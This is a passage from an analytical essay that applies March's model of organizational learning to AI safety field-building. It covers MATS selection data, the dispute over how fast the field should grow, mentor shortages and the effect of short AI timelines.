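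Recordings of the discussions show that 17 percent of the disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and in 21 percent they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. They disagreed about which projects to pursue even though they came from only two institutions, MATS and the research center Constellation. This disagreement is good for variety, but it makes it harder for the field to know whom to learn from.

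The proposals may have been too similar to tell apart. For a clearer test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best AI model they tested in August 2026, did so 60 percent of the time. These figures measure agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research.

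Suppose, generously, that the field could pick the better-informed of two people 77 percent of the time. In the fast-socializing organization discussed earlier, about 4 percent of newcomers had more accurate beliefs than the organization's code, and the code improved on balance only if nearly two-fifths of the people it learned from were in this superior group. If judges' impressions are normally distributed, they could reach that proportion only with a standard so high that they missed about 96 percent of the superior newcomers. If a quarter of newcomers were superior, the same judges could find about 80 percent of them and still reach that proportion. A field that recruits experienced researchers may therefore gain much more from imperfect judgment than March's organization could with random newcomers.

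MATS has also found it hard to predict who will do well. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application data explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. With only 55 to 67 fellows in each analysis, some of that would arise by chance. A coding test predicted who got in but had practically no correlation with later ratings. (Only people who got in have ratings, and most of them had presumably done well on the test, which makes any correlation harder to see.)

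Mentors' ratings of fellows may not distinguish good research from agreement with the mentor. They cover domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and a single factor accounts for 60 to 70 percent of the variation in all four. *MATS fellow selection* attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression influences every score. A fellow who did excellent work on a premise the mentor rejected might not stand out in these scores.

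AI systems now do some safety research themselves, but so far they seem to add more labor than variety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five AI agents devised training methods against ten measurable failures, such as sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had also submitted ideas, the agents' best methods beat the best human ones, typically within a working day, although the researchers had no chance to test and revise theirs. But 98 percent of the agents' methods for sycophancy used one basic technique, and 95 percent of those for power seeking used another, in both cases following the dominant literature. Like recruits who all learned from one source, even a large number of such agents are unlikely to correct an error in that literature.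 When an AI judge let through only novel methods, however, the winners became more novel than the human ideas and did at least as well on the agents' own benchmarks, though results on a separate audit were mixed. Novelty also does not guarantee quality. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), a test of AI-written proposals in four research areas, experts gave the lowest marks to proposals whose ideas no human paper shared.

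### The model's parts and their nearest counterparts

| Part of the model | Nearest counterpart in AI safety | How well it is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Which risks are real and which safety methods will work | Well for some known failures with benchmarks, poorly for future systems |
| Organizational code | Course curricula, research agendas, and MATS's reference ordering of risks | Partly written down, but hard to score for accuracy |
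| Members | About 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 | Roughly; McAleese's count may be much too low |
| Growth (g) | About 21 to 40 percent a year | Poorly; the answer depends on the method |
| Departures (d, or p3 without growth) | People who leave the field altogether | Indirectly, from the share of fellowship alumni still in it |
| Newcomer share (s) | Perhaps 21 to 39 percent a year | Calculated from the two rows above |
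| Newcomers' beliefs | Applicants' views before training | MATS scores one set of views, on the ranking of risks |
| Socialization rate (p1) | How soon newcomers adopt prevailing views | Not measured by the programs' reports, which cover skills and commitment |
| Code learning rate (p2) | How readily curricula and agendas follow the best-informed researchers | Not measured; ARENA revises its curriculum, but this doesn't show whose knowledge prompted the changes |
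| Superior group | Researchers who know better than the prevailing view | Baig and colleagues measure agreement among experts, which may differ from accuracy |
| Turbulence (p4) | How often new AI systems make accepted findings false | Not measured; release dates show only how often the systems change |

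## How fast AI safety communities should take in new people

People in AI safety have argued about growth for years, but nobody appears to have applied March's model to the question in AI safety or in effective altruism, the charitable movement from which much of the field came. The argument here is therefore reconstructed from the model, and most of the evidence for and against it comes from the existing dispute.

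### The dispute over growth

Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, wants the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) argues that the main constraint is a shortage of training programs and of people who start organizations. By Kidd's figures, applications from would-be MATS mentors grow 120 percent a year and applications from would-be fellows 80 percent, but the number of working researchers grows only 25 percent. The field would have to grow 33 percent a year to become 10 times larger in eight years, and 78 percent a year to become 100 times larger. If 10 percent of members also left each year, each year's newcomers would make up about a third of the field at the lower rate and half at the higher one.

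Kidd gives two main reasons for growing faster. Many research directions could use more people, and if the field lacks good ideas, it should look for them among the smart people outside it, who are the great majority. Kidd also notes that the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year while safety funders worried about diluting quality. On that worry, Kidd writes, "I confess that I don't really understand this concern." If weak applicants arrive, grantmakers and advanced programs can keep their standards high, and even if average quality fell, Kidd would expect the field to achieve more in total. (Kidd acknowledges a conflict of interest and describes the post as "hot takes".)

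The funder Coefficient Giving takes a similar view of recruitment. Bergal (2026) writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that someone who gets an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution.

In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) also argued that growth matters most while a movement is young, but added in 2017 that larger movements spend more effort on communication and coordination, so "doubling the size might be substantially less than doubling the value." A community may therefore do best to recruit most of those who have a lot to offer and few others. How large that community would be depends on the problem. Cotton-Barratt gives global poverty as a case where more supporters help even when there are already many, but doesn't classify AI safety.

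One commenter cited the Eternal September in reply to Kidd's puzzlement about dilution. Newcomers have time to absorb what a community knows and pass it on only while growth stays below some rate. Filtering also takes experienced people's time and makes it easier to overlook good applicants.

Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that filtering would work at all. He replied to Kidd that people who feel unfairly excluded "will now take an adversarial stance towards you". He argues that they learn to imitate good candidates, which makes every method of evaluating people less informative.

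A hypothetical example shows how far apart these positions are. Suppose a test passes 80 percent of suitable applicants and 10 percent of unsuitable ones. If half the applicants are suitable, 89 percent of those who pass are suitable. If wider outreach reduces the suitable share of applicants to 10 percent, only 47 percent of those who pass are suitable. If unsuitable applicants then learn to pass twice as often, the figure falls to 31 percent. Kidd can respond by making the test stricter, but this helps only if a stricter test still separates the two groups, and Habryka doubts that it would.

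The evidence from MATS is inconclusive. It accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and Kidd says that measures of technical ability rose throughout. Habryka thinks the median participant has become worse, and claims that half of participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd rejects that claim. Someone who attended both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had fallen slightly, with fewer very impressive people in the later cohort but also fewer very incompetent ones. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Kidd agrees that more mentors now care mainly about research ability, usually in machine learning, and thinks this is good.

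Habryka also doubts that growth does good even when the recruits are able. In 2023 Lightcone closed a shared office in Berkeley, largely because Habryka had lost confidence in the community the office was helping to expand. Another commenter, who had recruited for a safety institute between 2018 and 2020, recalled that the clearest effect on any participant was to send them to OpenAI, where they worked on making AI more capable. Kidd estimates that about 2 percent of MATS alumni do such work at leading AI companies. March's model doesn't include this risk, because its members can be ignorant but can't work against the organization's purpose.

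Alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, objects to whom the field recruits and what it rewards. He imagines two newcomers. Alice tries a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to other work. Bob tries an easier one, produces results, and keeps his funding whether or not the problem matters. If this happens across a field, mostly people like Bob remain. Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs, and proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and training of a "physics postdoc" into a mostly separate community.

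Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and the essay offers little argument for this. But the selection process is plausible even if the field is working on the right problems. A MATS mentor who commented on Kidd's post also noticed it, writing that mentors may want fellows to spend their time thinking, but projects with visible results help fellows' careers most.

### The argument from March's model

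Applied to AI safety, March's result would support a steady intake of new people as follows:

1. The field teaches newcomers its accepted views quickly.
2. Some of those views may be wrong in ways that established members no longer notice.
3. Newcomers bring beliefs that they did not get from the field.
4. The field can tell which newcomers are right where it is wrong.
5. Therefore a moderate, steady intake of newcomers improves what the field knows.

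Hiring practices, like the short, intensive training courses, are a reason to think that newcomers take up the field's views quickly. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organizations or work on recruitment. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice measured familiarity with the community, such as which events an applicant had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. Applicants therefore have a reason to learn the field's way of talking before they are hired.

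Habryka's complaint about MATS is evidence against fast socialization. If half the fellows finish a three-month program unable to explain the field's central worry, the field is teaching it slowly or not at all. But socialization may be fast for some beliefs and slow for others. Fellows may soon learn which experiments count as good work while hearing much less about why the work matters. March's model has only one socialization rate, so its lesson applies best to the beliefs newcomers adopt fastest, which in AI safety are probably beliefs about methods and projects.

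There is some evidence that insiders have missed mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose members often live, work and socialize together in a few cities. It also reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing, the older academic study of how computers handle language. They said that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain models' behavior from their inner workings, tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Dai thinks early AI safety researchers made a strategic mistake by giving too little weight to the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development. Some later changed their minds without publicly acknowledging the error, which Dai thinks makes others more likely to repeat it.

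But Dai, Wentworth and Habryka are established members of the field, so some insiders do notice what they consider its mistakes. If people in the field already hold the dissenting view, another newcomer who shares it adds little. The organization in March's model that socialized its members slowly was in this position over 20 periods, and turnover only reduced its code's knowledge. Still, a few well-known dissenters can't notice everything. The complaint about interpretability concerns knowledge that was common in a neighboring discipline, and someone from that discipline could have supplied it as soon as they joined. The case for taking in new people is therefore stronger when they bring technical knowledge from other fields than when they point out strategic errors that insiders already argue about.

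Whether newcomers' beliefs are independent depends on where the newcomers come from. Bergal reports a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 25 percent named a university group, 20 percent the careers service 80,000 Hours, and 11 percent the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the subject. Bergal presents the survey as evidence that recruitment programs work, but it also suggests that many recruits learned about the problem from a few sources. The respondents were not a representative sample, and their answers mostly reflect the years from 2020 to 2022. Bergal thinks more people have since come to AI safety directly instead of through effective altruism.

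The professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had an average of 15 years of experience in areas such as law, government and healthcare. Their beliefs are probably much more independent, but they had trouble getting into the field. A public health worker who commented on the article had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI work, although public health often requires decisions on new problems with too little information. So the people who apply to the field may hold more varied beliefs than the people who get in.

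The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the field can recognize who is right. In *The median researcher problem*, Wentworth claims that researchers of about average ability, rather than the most competent ones, mostly determine which ideas succeed in a field, because they do most of the spreading. In March's terms, such a field learns from all its members instead of from the superior group. When Chanda and colleagues simulated learning from all members, preserving varied beliefs no longer had a benefit.

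Wentworth's readers raised two good objections. One thought that a small minority has most of the influence in a typical field. Another pointed out that average engineers can recognize better ones by seeing whose machines work, so the problem should arise only in fields where judging research takes the same skill as doing it. AI safety includes both kinds of work. Researchers can test whether a method stops a model from flattering its users, but no current test shows whether a plan for controlling much more capable systems is sound.

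For the second kind of work, programs rely on experts, and someone has to choose them. One critic accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems. Kidd replied that the accusation referred to two people, that a committee had advised on the decision, and that choosing such a committee "necessarily entails some bias". Habryka is more pessimistic. He no longer expects arguments or data posted on the Effective Altruism Forum to change what the wider community does, including in AI safety research. If that is true of the whole field, its code learning rate is close to zero, and no rate of intake will improve its shared beliefs.

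So the conclusion holds only for part of the field's work. New people are most likely to correct the field where it teaches its views quickly, where another discipline knows something relevant, and where results show who was right. Interpretability methods meet these conditions fairly well. The question of whether to seek a pause in AI development does not, because nobody can run an experiment to settle it.

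### A cohort that shares one syllabus

If 150 people take the same course and all accept a mistaken view from its syllabus, doubling the cohort won't help to correct it.

Different syllabuses would help more. If five groups of thirty learned from five independent sources, the 150 recruits would be as likely to include someone with the right answer as five independent people would be.

A course could also teach some things quickly and leave others open. Newcomers in March's model have to learn most of the code before they can correct it. When the code is right on 24 of 30 points and they learn all of it quickly, about 4 percent outscore it after one period and 2 percent after two. Now suppose the course teaches twenty points and leaves newcomers with their own random beliefs on the other ten. Once they have learned the twenty, the share who outscore the code depends on how many of its six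 errors are among the open questions:

| Errors among the ten open questions | Newcomers who outscore the code |
|---|---|
| 6 | 21% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 4 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.04% |

Leaving questions open therefore works very well if the field's views on them are little better than guesses. If the course picks the questions at random, the field's views on them will contain two errors on average, and newcomers will know too little to correct anything. The field would need to know roughly where its evidence is weak, which is easier than knowing the right answers but still requires some honesty.

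*Cautious Exploitation* lends this some indirect support. It finds that changing beliefs slowly, while mostly choosing the options that currently look best, works well in a wide variety of settings. The support is indirect because the paper studies how organizations search for better alternatives, not how newcomers take up their colleagues' views.

For a cohort like this, the field should change the variety of sources and how quickly it inducts people before it changes the number of places. The easiest step would be to ask participants for their views on disputed questions before the first class and have someone outside the course read the answers.

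### An influx of experienced machine learning researchers

Experienced machine learning researchers bring knowledge from outside AI safety, but they may agree closely with one another. Suppose ten of them hold the same beliefs, which are right on 25 of the 30 points, while the code is right on 24. They are right on all six points where the code is wrong, but wrong on five where it is right.

Under March's rule, the ten newcomers are the whole superior group. With p2 = 0.5, the code has a 99.9 percent chance of switching to their view on each of the eleven disputed points. It gains six correct beliefs and loses five. The established members still hold those five beliefs, but they no longer outscore the code and will soon give the beliefs up if they learn quickly. A field that judged each disagreement correctly on its merits could have ended up right on all 30 points.

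In AI safety, one of those beliefs might be that advanced AI threatens human survival. Habryka feels "very doomy about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about x-risk" (existential risk). The MATS mentor quoted earlier prefers people who want to understand deeply how intelligence works, and sees concern about the risk as only sometimes a good sign of that. We can't use the model to decide who is right, but it shows that a field can lose true beliefs by learning from people who are better informed overall.

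Newcomers could also have no influence. Three organizations interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said they had difficulty interpreting credentials from outside the field. One person with about fifteen years of experience in digital products had found organizations that couldn't identify a use for those skills. Even broad hiring can leave an organization's beliefs unchanged. Ngo worries that Resolution, a well-funded organization that plans to automate alignment research, could become the center of principled alignment work "while retaining a more restrictive intellectual environment".

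The most important step here is to judge dissenting work better. When experienced newcomers disagree with the field, someone should write down exactly what they disagree about and, where possible, a test that would settle it, instead of deciding which group to trust. The groups should stay partly separate until the results are in. This is close to Wentworth's proposal for physicists, although simulations by Fang and colleagues support keeping some links between groups. Recruiting from several disciplines would also make it less likely that one outside consensus replaces the field's own.

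### Doubling in a year with few mentors

MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others was a major bottleneck. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors "before quality degrades", so organizations look for people who need hardly any supervision, and many promising juniors can't get in. According to the interviews, perhaps the most important skill is research taste, the ability to choose good problems and set priorities without constant guidance. Much of research taste is probably tacit knowledge, so a better handbook would not remove the need for mentors.

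Suppose a mentor can train three newcomers a year and 10 percent of the field's members leave each year. For the field to grow by 25 percent in a year, about 12 percent of members have to be mentors, and for it to double, about 37 percent have to be.

Newcomers learn more slowly if mentors aren't available. In the illustrative field with 25 percent growth, where newcomers adopt nine-tenths of the prevailing views within a year, about 14 percent of members have not yet adopted the prevailing view on a given question. After a year in which the field doubles, that share is 28 percent if newcomers learn as fast as before. It is 43 percent if their learning slows in proportion to the number of established members per newcomer. If the code is right on 80 percent of points and newcomers are right on a third, members' average knowledge is 73 percent in the 25 percent growth case and 60 percent in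 the case with doubling and slower learning.

The code may be safe in March's model, because members whose beliefs are less accurate than the code's don't influence it. It is less safe if ideas spread by popularity, as Wentworth thinks they do. Suppose every established member holds a true belief and nobody teaches it to the newcomers. After the group doubles once, the newcomers can't outvote the established members. After it doubles again, they outnumber them three to one, and the true belief is outvoted if more than two-thirds of the newcomers reject it.

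Kidd could reply that many people want to be mentors. MATS accepted 27 percent of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 program, down from all of them in summer 2022. If the people it rejected would have been good mentors, the shortage comes from selection and MATS could relieve it quickly. If not, accepting them would give more newcomers a mentor but do little to help them learn.

Organizations can also give each mentor time for more newcomers by recruiting research managers to take over scheduling and routine supervision. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest gains in building the field come from recruiting such "amplifiers", people who manage projects and help other researchers get more done. In an earlier round of interviews, published in 2024, MATS found that safety organizations with 10 to 30 staff needed amplifiers more than they needed people to run experiments.

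The practical choice for a field in this position is to take in new people only as fast as its mentors can support them, and to raise that limit by adding mentors and managers. Taking in many juniors at once might also prepare them for jobs that are about to disappear. The organizations that MATS interviewed in 2025 expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They also found that senior engineers used AI tools more effectively, because juniors often accepted poor output uncritically.

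### Fast-changing AI and short timelines

Rapid change in AI strengthens the case for new people because existing knowledge goes out of date. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that "Three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. In March's simulation of a changing world, the beliefs of an organization without turnover became no more accurate than chance. Newcomers also have less to catch up on when much of what their seniors learned no longer applies.

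But newcomers can be out of date too. March's recruits hold random beliefs, some of which happen to fit the new conditions. Someone who took a course written two years ago may instead bring the same outdated beliefs as everyone else. Rapid change makes new beliefs more valuable, but existing researchers can also supply them, because those who work with new AI systems every day can notice for themselves that an old finding no longer holds. Members in March's model can't do this.

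Short timelines weaken the case for growth because recruits have less time to make up for the effort of training them. Cotton-Barratt measures the benefit of speeding up a movement's growth as the time gained multiplied by the difference between its eventual and current sizes. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement of 10,000 people grows by ten a day towards 100,000, and each extra recruit is worth about 25 years of work. Most of that comes from the movement reaching a larger size sooner.

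A short deadline removes much of this benefit. If a field of 1,100 people grows by 25 percent a year, and each extra member attracts others at the same rate, one more recruit today adds about 37 person-years of work over ten years, of which only ten are the recruit's own. Over three years, the total is about four, of which three are the recruit's own. Bergal's multiplier effect is therefore large if the field has a decade but modest if it has three years. Subtracting the mentors' time would lower both figures.

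In Jo's model, the best turnover rate rises as the deadline gets closer, which seems to favor taking in more people late. But the gain was small when only two periods were left, and the model's newcomers need no mentors. In a real field, bringing in many people just before a deadline would use up experienced members' time when the field could least spare it.

Someone who expects very capable AI within two or three years should therefore care less about total intake and more about recruits who need little training, such as experienced researchers from neighboring disciplines. They should also care more about judging the field's existing dissent, which can correct mistakes without waiting for anyone to learn the subject. Short timelines make this harder because researchers may skip writing up their work, and outsiders can't check work that isn't written up. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment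 Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence in two years might feel there is no time to stand around writing papers.
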